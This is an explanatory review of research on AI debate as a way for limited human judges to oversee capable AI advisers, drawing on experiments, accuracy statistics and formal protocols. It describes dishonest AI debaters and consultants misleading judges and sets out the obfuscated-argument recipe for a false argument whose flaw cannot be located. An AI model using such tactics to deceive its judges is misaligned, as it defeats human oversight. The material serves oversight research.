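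When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 seldom offered new quotations and was bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). The models people consult today argue much better.

Michael and colleagues also reviewed the sessions with human experts in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The researchers expect better debaters to miss important evidence less often, and they expect judges to fail more often to get key evidence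 out of better consultants. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. The researchers selected 21 human judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well, and these judges had practised for several weeks. The judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

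Letting the judges ask questions during debates did not change their accuracy. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since judges can use questions to steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Perhaps a well-informed opponent had already raised the questions that mattered. Judges could also tell fairly well when they were likely to be right. In the debates without questions, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

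### How the skill of the debaters matters

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters help or mislead a judge, using an AI model as the judge. They gave each debater two ratings on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rank players. One rating was for defending right answers and the other for defending wrong ones. If *R* is the rating of the debater with the right answer and *W* that of the opponent with the wrong one, the chance that the judge picks the right answer is

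1 / (1 + 10^((*W* − *R*)/400))

When copies of one model argue both sides, the model's general skill cancels out. Only the difference between its rating when arguing for the right answer (*R*) and its rating when arguing for the wrong one (*W*) matters. If the two are equal, the judge does no better than a coin toss. If *R* is 100 points higher, she is right 64% of the time, and if it is 300 points higher, about 85%. The hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie means that *R* is larger than *W*.

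In these experiments, debaters had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer, and that advantage grew as they became more persuasive, so the judge became more accurate. Making consultants more persuasive helped them more when they were wrong, which lowered the judge's accuracy.

This is the best support for the hypothesis in any of these experiments, but it depends on the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. Their debaters had also received training that encourages honesty, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for a model that tends to deceive.

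### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have stronger feelings than they do about the plot of an unfamiliar science-fiction story. They recruited 68 judges in the United States from 650 candidates. Half of the judges had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. The judges rated claims as true or false, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued in three rounds and cited scientific sources, and judges could question it. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

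| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by 6.9 percentage points overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate helped judges with mainstream views most. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, compared with 4.7 points higher for sceptics. But debate itself improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point gap was not significant, and neither was the difference between the two groups in the researchers' statistical model (p = 0.13). The study therefore provides no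 good evidence that debate works better for people with one set of views. The researchers also tried claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

The judges were overconfident under both protocols. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancies, considerably worse.

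### Debates without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5, in five experiments with 507 participants. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For one question, participants had to decide whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only researched them and given up. The debater defending the false answer had to argue throughout as if reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, and reasoned that nobody can ban something that does not exist.

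Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist, and the researchers balanced the samples so that roughly half held a false belief. Participants then answered the specific question, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Debates had three rounds of up to 100 words per side. There were no documents to quote from, and participants were told not to look anything up.

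| What people did | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% |

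Only the improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Even with that improvement, people who had read a debate between two copies of a very capable model were right only slightly more often than if they had guessed. They gave 53 right answers out of 92, and guessing would produce at least that many about 9% of the time.

The participants who answered a related question read a debate on one topic and then judged a different claim. For example, they read the debate about the supersonic ban and then judged a claim about an aircraft accident in 2000. Carro and colleagues interpret their 58.4% accuracy as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the result was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference from the ordinary debate could be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

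An ordinary debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among people with a false general belief, but most of them still ended up with the wrong answer. Among people with a true general belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. The researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them. At least one statement they treated as true is debatable, namely that 3D printing has already made it possible to produce human organs.

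Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, compared with a rise from 58% to 68% for those who read an ordinary debate. After debates, confidence was a somewhat useful guide to accuracy. People were right in 75% of the verdicts they held with at least 85% confidence, but these were little more than a quarter of all verdicts. The practised judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues were right far more often when they felt sure.

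### Whether debate did better than consultancy

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But showing that the two protocols differ requires comparing them directly, and a significant improvement under only one of them is not enough.

After an ordinary debate, 53 of 92 people were right, compared with 39 of 80 after a consultancy. If the two protocols were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.25). The result is stronger when comparing changes in accuracy: debate readers gained 16 points, while consultancy readers lost 2.5 (p ≈ 0.03, without correcting for other tests). However, the debate readers started ten points lower, and people who are mostly guessing tend to drift back towards 50% when they answer again, whatever they read in between.

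A larger sample reduces that problem. Participants who later joined discussions had first read a debate and answered alone, and including them gives 324 debate readers, of whom 48.5% were right before reading and 58.6% after. They changed 58 answers from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, which is strong evidence that reading a debate helped. The change in accuracy was about 13 percentage points better with debate than with consultancy, but in this larger sample the difference is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.10). The consultancy group had only 80 people, too few to settle the comparison. The evidence that debate does better than consultancy comes mainly from the experiments with stories and with COVID-19 claims.

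When debate had an advantage, it was because more people kept their right answers. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 18 of the 41 participants who began with the right answer gave it up after a consultancy (44%), compared with 4 of 38 after an ordinary debate (11%). In the two discussion experiments, 11% and 26% gave up a right answer after reading the debate. Consultancy corrected wrong answers at least as often as debate, in 16 of 39 cases (41%) compared with 19 of 54 (35%).

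The COVID-19 experiment shows the same pattern. Among judges who began with low confidence in a right answer, 41% abandoned it after a consultancy and 12% after a debate, and the difference was also significant among more confident judges. Debate and consultancy did not differ significantly in how often judges corrected wrong answers, at any level of confidence. These results make sense if people tend to move towards the view of whoever is talking to them. A consultant with the right answer can then correct a mistaken judge alone, but when a consultant with the wrong answer argues against a correct belief, nobody is there to defend it. If the official correctly suspected at the start that bid B was better, an opposing adviser would help her keep that view.

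### Human juries

The city could also have several people judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three participants who had separately read the same debate, and counted their answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both improvements were significant. The weighted vote was the most accurate of all the protocols with human judges, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups out of 72.

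Most of the advantage over single judges is what ordinary arithmetic predicts. If each of three people is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*² × (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.586, the average across the three debate experiments, this gives about 63%. Fifteen independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would produce a correct majority about 79% of the time. In practice their errors would overlap, because they would all have read the same arguments. Groups in which most members began with a true general belief voted correctly 83% of the time after the debate, compared with 42% for groups in which most began with a false one. The city should therefore avoid a jury of people who all think alike, although it may not know which of their shared beliefs are false.

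Discussing the debate barely changed people's accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Other people discussed the debate with two AI judges, one arguing for each answer, and their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Confidence rose by about five points in both cases. A city that wanted several opinions would do better to collect them separately and count them than to hold a meeting.

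### Mixed results for AI judges

Cities and developers might prefer AI judges because they are cheaper. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges on much the same debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 27% when it came second, so it was responding largely to the order.

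The larger models had probably learned the facts in training, so a debate could add little. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told the models to hold a false general belief. After reading debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became even less accurate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. The researchers had also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions.

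Discussion could do more harm among AI judges than among people. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because members in the minority gave in even when they were right. But in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### What separates the gains from the null results

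The table compares the experiments that tested both debate and consultancy with human judges. For the last two, the unaided column gives the debate group's accuracy, then the consultancy group's.

| Experiment | Debaters | Evidence they could show | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Checked quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Checked quotations | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
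| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Checked quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations | 63% and 61% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 41% and 51% | 49% | 58% |

Accuracy after debates was highest where debaters could show the judge evidence that she lacked and knew to be genuine. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. However, their human participants also lacked information, but they could not check what the debaters told them, so they had no way to tell an invented fact in a 100-word argument from a real one.

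Prior belief probably explains some of the remaining difference. A judge with no view about a story can follow the better evidence, while the people who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed had to give up that idea before the right answer made sense. Low initial confidence also seems to help. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started out unsure finished at 77% after a debate, compared with 71% for confident judges. Carro and colleagues saw a similar tendency, but it was not significant.

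Very short debates may fail because nobody has time to answer a false claim. That would fit both the null results of Parrish and colleagues and the mistakes judges made when they stopped after one round. But length cannot be the whole explanation, since the debates in Khan's and Carro's experiments all had three rounds, although Khan's limit was 900 words for a whole debate and Carro's was 600.

Skilled debaters helped when they had good evidence. The human debaters of 2023 did better than GPT-4 largely because they chose better quotations. Yet with Claude Opus 4.5, which is far more capable than GPT-4 Turbo, judges scored 58%. If a judge can't check anything, extra skill may help the side with the wrong answer as much as the side with the right one, leaving the difference between *R* and *W* unchanged.

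The judges also differed. Khan and colleagues selected and trained theirs, and Michael and colleagues relied mostly on experienced debaters, whereas most participants in the newest experiment were online workers who judged a single debate. The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each factor contributes.

The official's decision resembles the story experiments in that the engineering studies are long documents her advisers can quote. If the studies ran to 600 pages and the debaters showed her the same share of them as the judges saw of the stories, she would read about 21 pages. But those judges could understand any sentence they saw, while she may not understand a genuine quotation from a hydraulic model and would then have to take the debaters' word for it.

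### Whether a consultant who is wrong half the time is a fair comparison

In all of these experiments, the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time, so judges started with even odds, as in a debate. Michael and colleagues also see this as the worst case of training on human approval, in which an adviser has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Both their study and that of Khan and colleagues gave the consultant twice as much space per turn as each debater, so the judge received as much argument from one consultant as from two debaters.

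Real advisers are usually right more often than that, which makes consultancy look better. The experiments by Michael and by Rahman are reported in enough detail to separate the cases where the adviser is right from those where it is wrong. The last column of the table shows how often an adviser would have to be right for judges to do as well with consultancy as with debate.

| Experiment | Judge right when the consultant was right | Judge right when the consultant was wrong | Judge right after debate | Consultancy catches up if the adviser is right |
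|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | About 88% | 60% | 84% | About 86% of the time |
| Rahman and colleagues | 84% | 37% | 70% | About 70% of the time |

So if the adviser were right 90% of the time, both groups of judges would have been more accurate with consultancy than with debate. These estimates are rough, because people would trust a reliable adviser more, and so would reject its good advice less often and catch fewer of its mistakes.

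An even split is therefore a poor model of everyday use, but it shows what happens when the advice is wrong. In those cases the COVID-19 judges were right 37% of the time with a consultant, compared with 70% after debates. The official would gain little from holding a debate over every routine question, but she has good reason to hold one when somebody stands to profit from the answer.

### When an adviser argues against its own lean

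The official's first adviser secretly favours bid A, so it could argue badly if the draw assigns it to defend bid B. In *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and colleagues found out which side of subjective questions each model preferred, then tested the models as debaters on those questions. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they agreed with.

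This helps a judge if the adviser's belief is correct, and it may be one reason why the truth had an advantage in the earlier experiments. It hurts her if training or an owner has given the adviser a mistaken or slanted view. Many experiments use two copies of the same model, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026. Two copies of an adviser that favours A would probably produce a strong case for A and a weak one for B, even if the debate looked balanced.

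The city could hold the debate twice, with the advisers switching sides the second time. If the same adviser won both times, the official would learn which adviser argues better but little about the bids. If the same bid won both times, that would be better evidence of its merit, provided that the advisers came from different developers and shared no interest in the contract. With two copies of a single slanted adviser, bid A could win both debates even if it was the worse bid.

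## How debate rules let a limited judge check a long argument

The debaters in those experiments could argue however they liked, within a word limit. Stricter rules can narrow a dispute to a single point that the judge is able to settle. Suppose the adviser for bid A claims that A's 1,024 cost items add up to $40.0 million, and the adviser for bid B says this total is wrong. The official has no time to check 1,024 prices, but she can settle the dispute by checking one:

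1. The adviser for A divides the list in half and states a total for each half. The two totals must add up to $40.0 million.
2. The opponent names the half whose total it says is wrong.
3. The adviser divides that half in two and states totals that must add up to the one it gave before. The opponent again names one, and so on.
4. After ten rounds a single item is left, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The official compares the adviser's price for it with the supplier's quotation. If they match, the adviser wins. If not, the opponent wins.

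Suppose the adviser has understated item 700 by $1.2 million. The opponent names items 513 to 1,024, then 513 to 768, then 641 to 768, and seven rounds later only item 700 remains. The adviser can move the error to other items but cannot remove it, since two numbers that add up to a wrong total cannot both be right. If $40.0 million is correct, the adviser wins by telling the truth, because the opponent cannot name a half with a wrong total.

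The official does ten additions and spends about ten minutes checking a price, whereas when she questioned a single adviser, she needed 3,067 random checks to limit the risk of missing one false item to 5%. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the list, so a million items would take only 20 rounds.

### What a second debater adds in theory

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues described a similar game for counting prime numbers. They also used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts questions by the resources needed to answer them, to work out how much a second debater could add. They replaced the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that runs in *polynomial time*, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, *n*. For a question of 100 characters, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

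| Who helps the judge | The answer to question *q* is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| One adviser, who supplies a proof *x* | ∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
| Two debaters, who alternate for many turns | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ …: *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". P contains the questions that the judge can answer alone, such as whether a column of figures adds up to a given total.

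NP contains the questions where the official can check a proof of a "yes" answer, even if she could not have found it herself. For example, it may be very hard to work out whether the builders can fit 200 tasks into 18 months without needing a crew in two places at once. But if an adviser produces a timetable, the official can check it quickly. If no such timetable exists, the adviser may have no short proof of that to show her.

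PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player can force a win from a given position in Go, if the rules limit the number of moves. A novice cannot tell who would win by looking at the board, but if two perfect players finish the game, she only has to count the score. She sees one path through the huge tree of possible moves that the players had to consider.

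Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer through a debate with polynomially many statements, if the debaters play optimally. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE contains many problems outside NP.

In optimal play, each debater always makes the best possible statement, taking every possible reply into account. This could require more computation than any real machine can do. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy and do not expect AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The judge in the theorem also never makes a mistake.

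Irving and colleagues tried debate in one small experiment. Two AI agents argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to the judge, an image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them. The researchers consider this restriction essential, because agents cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody shows the coin.

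### Limiting the work of the honest debater

A debater with the right answer can help the judge only if it can win in a practical amount of time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore required that the honest debater be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They also allowed steps that depend on human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear flaw.

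In the simplest version, one debater writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. For example, the adviser for bid A might need 50,000 steps to get from the engineering studies to its recommendation, but the official would judge only one.

The main theorem for this version covers any problem that a computer can solve in *T* steps when it can put questions of length *l* to a person. It gives a protocol with these costs:

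- The honest debater does *O*(*T* log *T*) work.
- The judge does *O*(*l* log *T*) work.
- The judge needs *O*(1) human judgments.

The notation *O*(…) means "at most a constant multiple of", so *O*(1) is a number that does not grow with the length of the argument. The parties can cross-examine copies of each debater, and the judge reads only selected parts of the transcript.

People do not always agree on questions of judgment, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a version of debate in which a debater predicts how people would answer. In their example, an AI debater reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent challenges this step, the raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

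This version works well only if small errors in the predictions cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. A calculation is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the raters' probabilities by at most *ε* changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most *K* × *ε*. For such a calculation, the judge needs *O*(*K*²) human judgments, and the honest side wins at least three times in five. Repeating the debate can raise that rate.

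The number of judgments is constant, but it can still be large. With the paper's constants, a challenge takes 192 × (150*K*)² × log 100 judgments, or about 20 million when *K* is 1. The researchers chose those constants to make a proof work, and a practical version would require less certainty, but the theorem does not guarantee that a handful of raters would be enough.

The bigger limitation is that the debater must write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that a person could check may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. An engineer who has inspected fifty tidal gates may see at once that a design will silt up, but could need hundreds of pages to prove it to the official.

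### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits (zeros and ones) of the question and transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. They call the smallest number that suffices for a yes-or-no function *f* its *debate query complexity*, or DQC(*f*).

They treat a calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other either accepts the calculation or points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that gate, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, this gives

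DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3

A calculation with about a million gates (2²⁰) therefore requires the judge to read at most 23 bits.

The main theorem of the paper is

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ *O*(log *n*)}

The "poly" means the judge may also use a prepared reference sheet of polynomial length, the same for all questions of a given length. If an efficient judge can decide a question through debate, she can do so by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Questions outside this class require her to read more.

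No protocol can do much better. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must inspect at least log₂(*n*) bits, because each bit she reads has two possible values, so reading *k* bits can lead her to at most about 2ᵏ different places. Letting her choose places at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits requires only around 20 readings, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a question in which every bit matters, and their upper limit rises with the length of the calculation, reaching about 63 for one with 10¹⁸ gates. Even 63 bits is very little, but reading a bit is much easier than judging a step in an engineering argument. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and puts no limit on how much they write. The researchers list as open questions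 whether the result holds with weaker debaters and whether debates between real language models need so little checking.

### When the opponent cannot find the error

The halving game works because the opponent can tell which half of the cost estimate is wrong. Suppose instead that the opponent knows the total is too low, because an identical barrier elsewhere cost $1.2 million more, but cannot price the individual items. It then has to guess in each round which half contains the error. If one item is wrong, its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The rest of the time, the official checks a correct price and wrongly decides for the adviser.

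Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020). They found that when people debated physics questions under rules that repeatedly narrowed the dispute, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side knew where the error was.

For example, computers can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can split the claim into "it has no factor below *X*" and "it has no factor above *X*". The opponent knows that at least one of these is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. For some numbers, nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

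If the judge accepts the opponent's word that there is an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent could exploit this by saying the same about any long, correct argument. Whether the opponent is honest or not, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step she checks is right.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the prime-number trick would fool a judge for long, because it looks so different from an honest proof. They were more worried by the physics debates, where it seemed possible to build a false argument of this kind for every question they studied and where they found no reliable way to distinguish it from an honest one. The recipe is roughly as follows:

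1. Choose a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim would support your answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that it is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Repeat the process to defend the subclaim.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or relying on several false assumptions from which it can easily derive a false answer. The debater does not need to know which assumptions are false.

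Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust a long argument only if searching it at random would reveal a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They think debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only conclusions in MA, a complexity class like NP in which the judge may also use random numbers. If so, the second debater loses most of the advantage it had under optimal play.

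### Betting on the opponent's estimates

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to locate the error. Their paper first appeared in 2025, but its main theorem contained a mistake, which three researchers found and corrected. One debater, the prover, breaks up the claim. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

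1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too low or too high, or that it is about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. These imply a new probability for the claim above. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover bet on, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
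5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true, and her verdict settles the final bet.

Suppose the estimator gives a 40% chance to the claim that most of the ten engineering studies favour bid A. The prover bets that 40% is too low. If the estimator's figures for the individual studies imply 70%, the prover gains 0.3 points. The estimator could avoid this loss by also giving low figures for the studies, such as 60% for the claim that study 4 favours A. But the prover can then choose study 4 and bet again. If the official reads the study and agrees that it favours A, the prover gains 0.4 points, because the right figure was 100%.

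(In the full rules, the stakes grow from one level to the next, so that an honest prover's gain when it exposes the estimator outweighs any earlier losses. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if the estimator's opening probability supports its answer.)

An estimator that can detect an error in the total of the cost estimate, but can't locate it, can now express that. It gives a probability of zero that the total is right, 1/2 for each half of the list, 3/4 for each quarter, and so on up to 1,023/1,024 for each item. If the prover can't locate the error either, it cannot gain on average from any bet. For example, betting that the probability for a single item is too low would win 1/1,024 of a point 1,023 times out of 1,024, and lose 1,023/1,024 of a point the other time.

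But a dishonest estimator could give the same figures when the total is right. The prover would then be certain to win its last bet, but would gain only 1/1,024 of a point. It would take a great many debates to distinguish this reward from zero.

### Stable and unstable claims

The estimator can hide in this example because a single wrong item, out of 1,024, makes the total wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call *ρ-stability*. Suppose the chance of error in each subclaim is at most *ε*, and the errors may be related in any way. The claim is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*,

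P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

A lower *ρ* means a more stable claim. If a conclusion requires all *q* of its subclaims to be true, its *ρ* is *q*, because one false subclaim placed at random always makes the conclusion false, while each subclaim has only a 1/*q* chance of being the false one.

Another example is the claim that at least six of the ten engineering studies favour bid A. If eight do, three of those results would have to change to make the claim false. Choosing the three at random gives each of the eight a 3/8 chance of changing, so *ρ* is 8/3, or about 2.7. If exactly six favour A, changing any one result makes the claim false, so each has a 1/6 chance and *ρ* is 6. A conclusion that rests on a single fact has a *ρ* of 1, because the debaters can go straight to that fact.

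Suppose the debate has *d* levels below the main claim. If the claim is *ρ*-stable at every level and the prover can answer every subclaim, an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. Against any strategy the prover might use, there is also an estimator that limits the prover's average earnings to

P(the prover's answer is right) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

where more computing power makes the margin *η* smaller. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one, and training on these rewards should push it towards the truth.

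If nobody can find a stable way to split a true claim, the honest prover may lose. The protocol therefore errs by rejecting true claims instead of accepting false ones. The official might then get no useful answer when a correct recommendation depends on a delicate calculation.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. The computing power the estimator needs grows with 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The researchers prove that a suitable estimator exists by building one with a procedure that already has the right answers. Developers cannot run that procedure when they do not know the answers, so ordinary training would have to produce the estimator some other way.

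### Choosing a subclaim at random

Four of the same researchers designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In the rules that Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe, the opponent gives no probabilities and does not need to know which subclaims are false:

1. The adviser splits its claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Its answers must imply the original claim, or it loses.
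2. The opponent calculates *ρ* for this split. If *ρ* is above an agreed limit, the adviser loses.
3. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, and is more likely to pick those that matter more to the conclusion.
4. The debaters repeat this for the chosen subclaim until they reach the last level, where the judge decides whether the adviser's answer is right.

Suppose the adviser says that eight of the ten studies favour bid A, when only five do. It must have lied about at least three of the eight. If the opponent picks one of the eight at random, it has at least a 3/8 chance of picking a lie. The same reasoning works for other ways of combining subclaims, where the opponent solves a standard optimisation problem to find the probability with which to pick each subclaim. The chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/*ρ* at each level, so it is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ over *d* levels.

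A single debate can therefore miss a false claim quite often, so the judge has to repeat the debate. The table shows how many debates would give at least a 95% chance of catching a false claim when there are two levels and each claim has ten subclaims. Checking every bottom-level subclaim would take 100 judgments.

| What each claim requires | *ρ* | Minimum chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates needed |
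|---|---|---|---|
| At least six true subclaims, and the adviser claims eight | 2.7 | 14% | 20 |
| At least six true subclaims, and the adviser claims six | 6 | 2.8% | 107 |
| Ten true subclaims | 10 | 1% | 299 |

The protocol saves the official most of the work for stable claims, but for the other two she would do better to check everything once, if she has time for 100 judgments.

Sensitive debate gives honest debaters a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, which relies on a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best reply to it. For each dishonest prover there is an estimator that can deal with it, but different provers may require different estimators. In sensitive debate, following the rules honestly is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that neither debater could do better with another strategy, whatever its opponent does.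 Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Their guarantee also holds for every individual question, not just on average.

They also proved that their protocol is *instance-optimal*. An ordinary lower bound shows that some hard question requires a certain amount of work, and another protocol might still be much faster on the question at hand. Li and colleagues show that for each particular question with a given tree of subclaims, no protocol can need substantially fewer judgments than theirs. If *ρ* is at least a given value at every level, a checker who wants an error rate of at most *ε* must ask at least

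(1 − 2*ε*) × *ρ*ᵈ

questions of human judgment. This count includes the opponent's own predictions of what people would say. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs only a few human judgments because the debaters do all the predicting, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible for most large trees.

The limit applies when the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for a verdict on one question at a time, and when every question at the bottom of the tree is different. A protocol could do better if human judgments followed a known mathematical pattern. One protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) relies on such a pattern and needs only a single adviser. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could describe real human judgment precisely enough to go beyond asking for verdicts.

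### Whether real advice meets the conditions

All of these protocols end with a step the judge can settle. For the cost estimate, the official can do this if the city has a quotation for each item. But if some prices are engineers' estimates, the adviser could spread its $1.2 million error over the whole list. Each item would then be about $1,200 too low, or 3% of the average price, and the official could not tell whether an estimate was off by 3%.

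Barnes and Christiano had similar trouble with physics questions. Their judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the last step, a requirement the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. The theorems assume that the final judgments are right, or that their errors are random in a way that repetition can correct. They do not cover a judge who regularly makes the same mistake.

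Real advice is often unstable too. The claim that the barrier will hold back a severe flood may depend on forty steps in a hydraulic calculation, all of which must be right. Its *ρ* is then 40, and if only one step is wrong, an opponent that picks a step at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding it. An opponent that understands hydraulics could identify the wrong step directly, so the official should prefer an opponent that can find errors over one that can only estimate how likely they are.

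Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check formal proofs of the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. The city could recalculate the cost estimate in a spreadsheet and have the advisers debate how to weigh the engineering studies.

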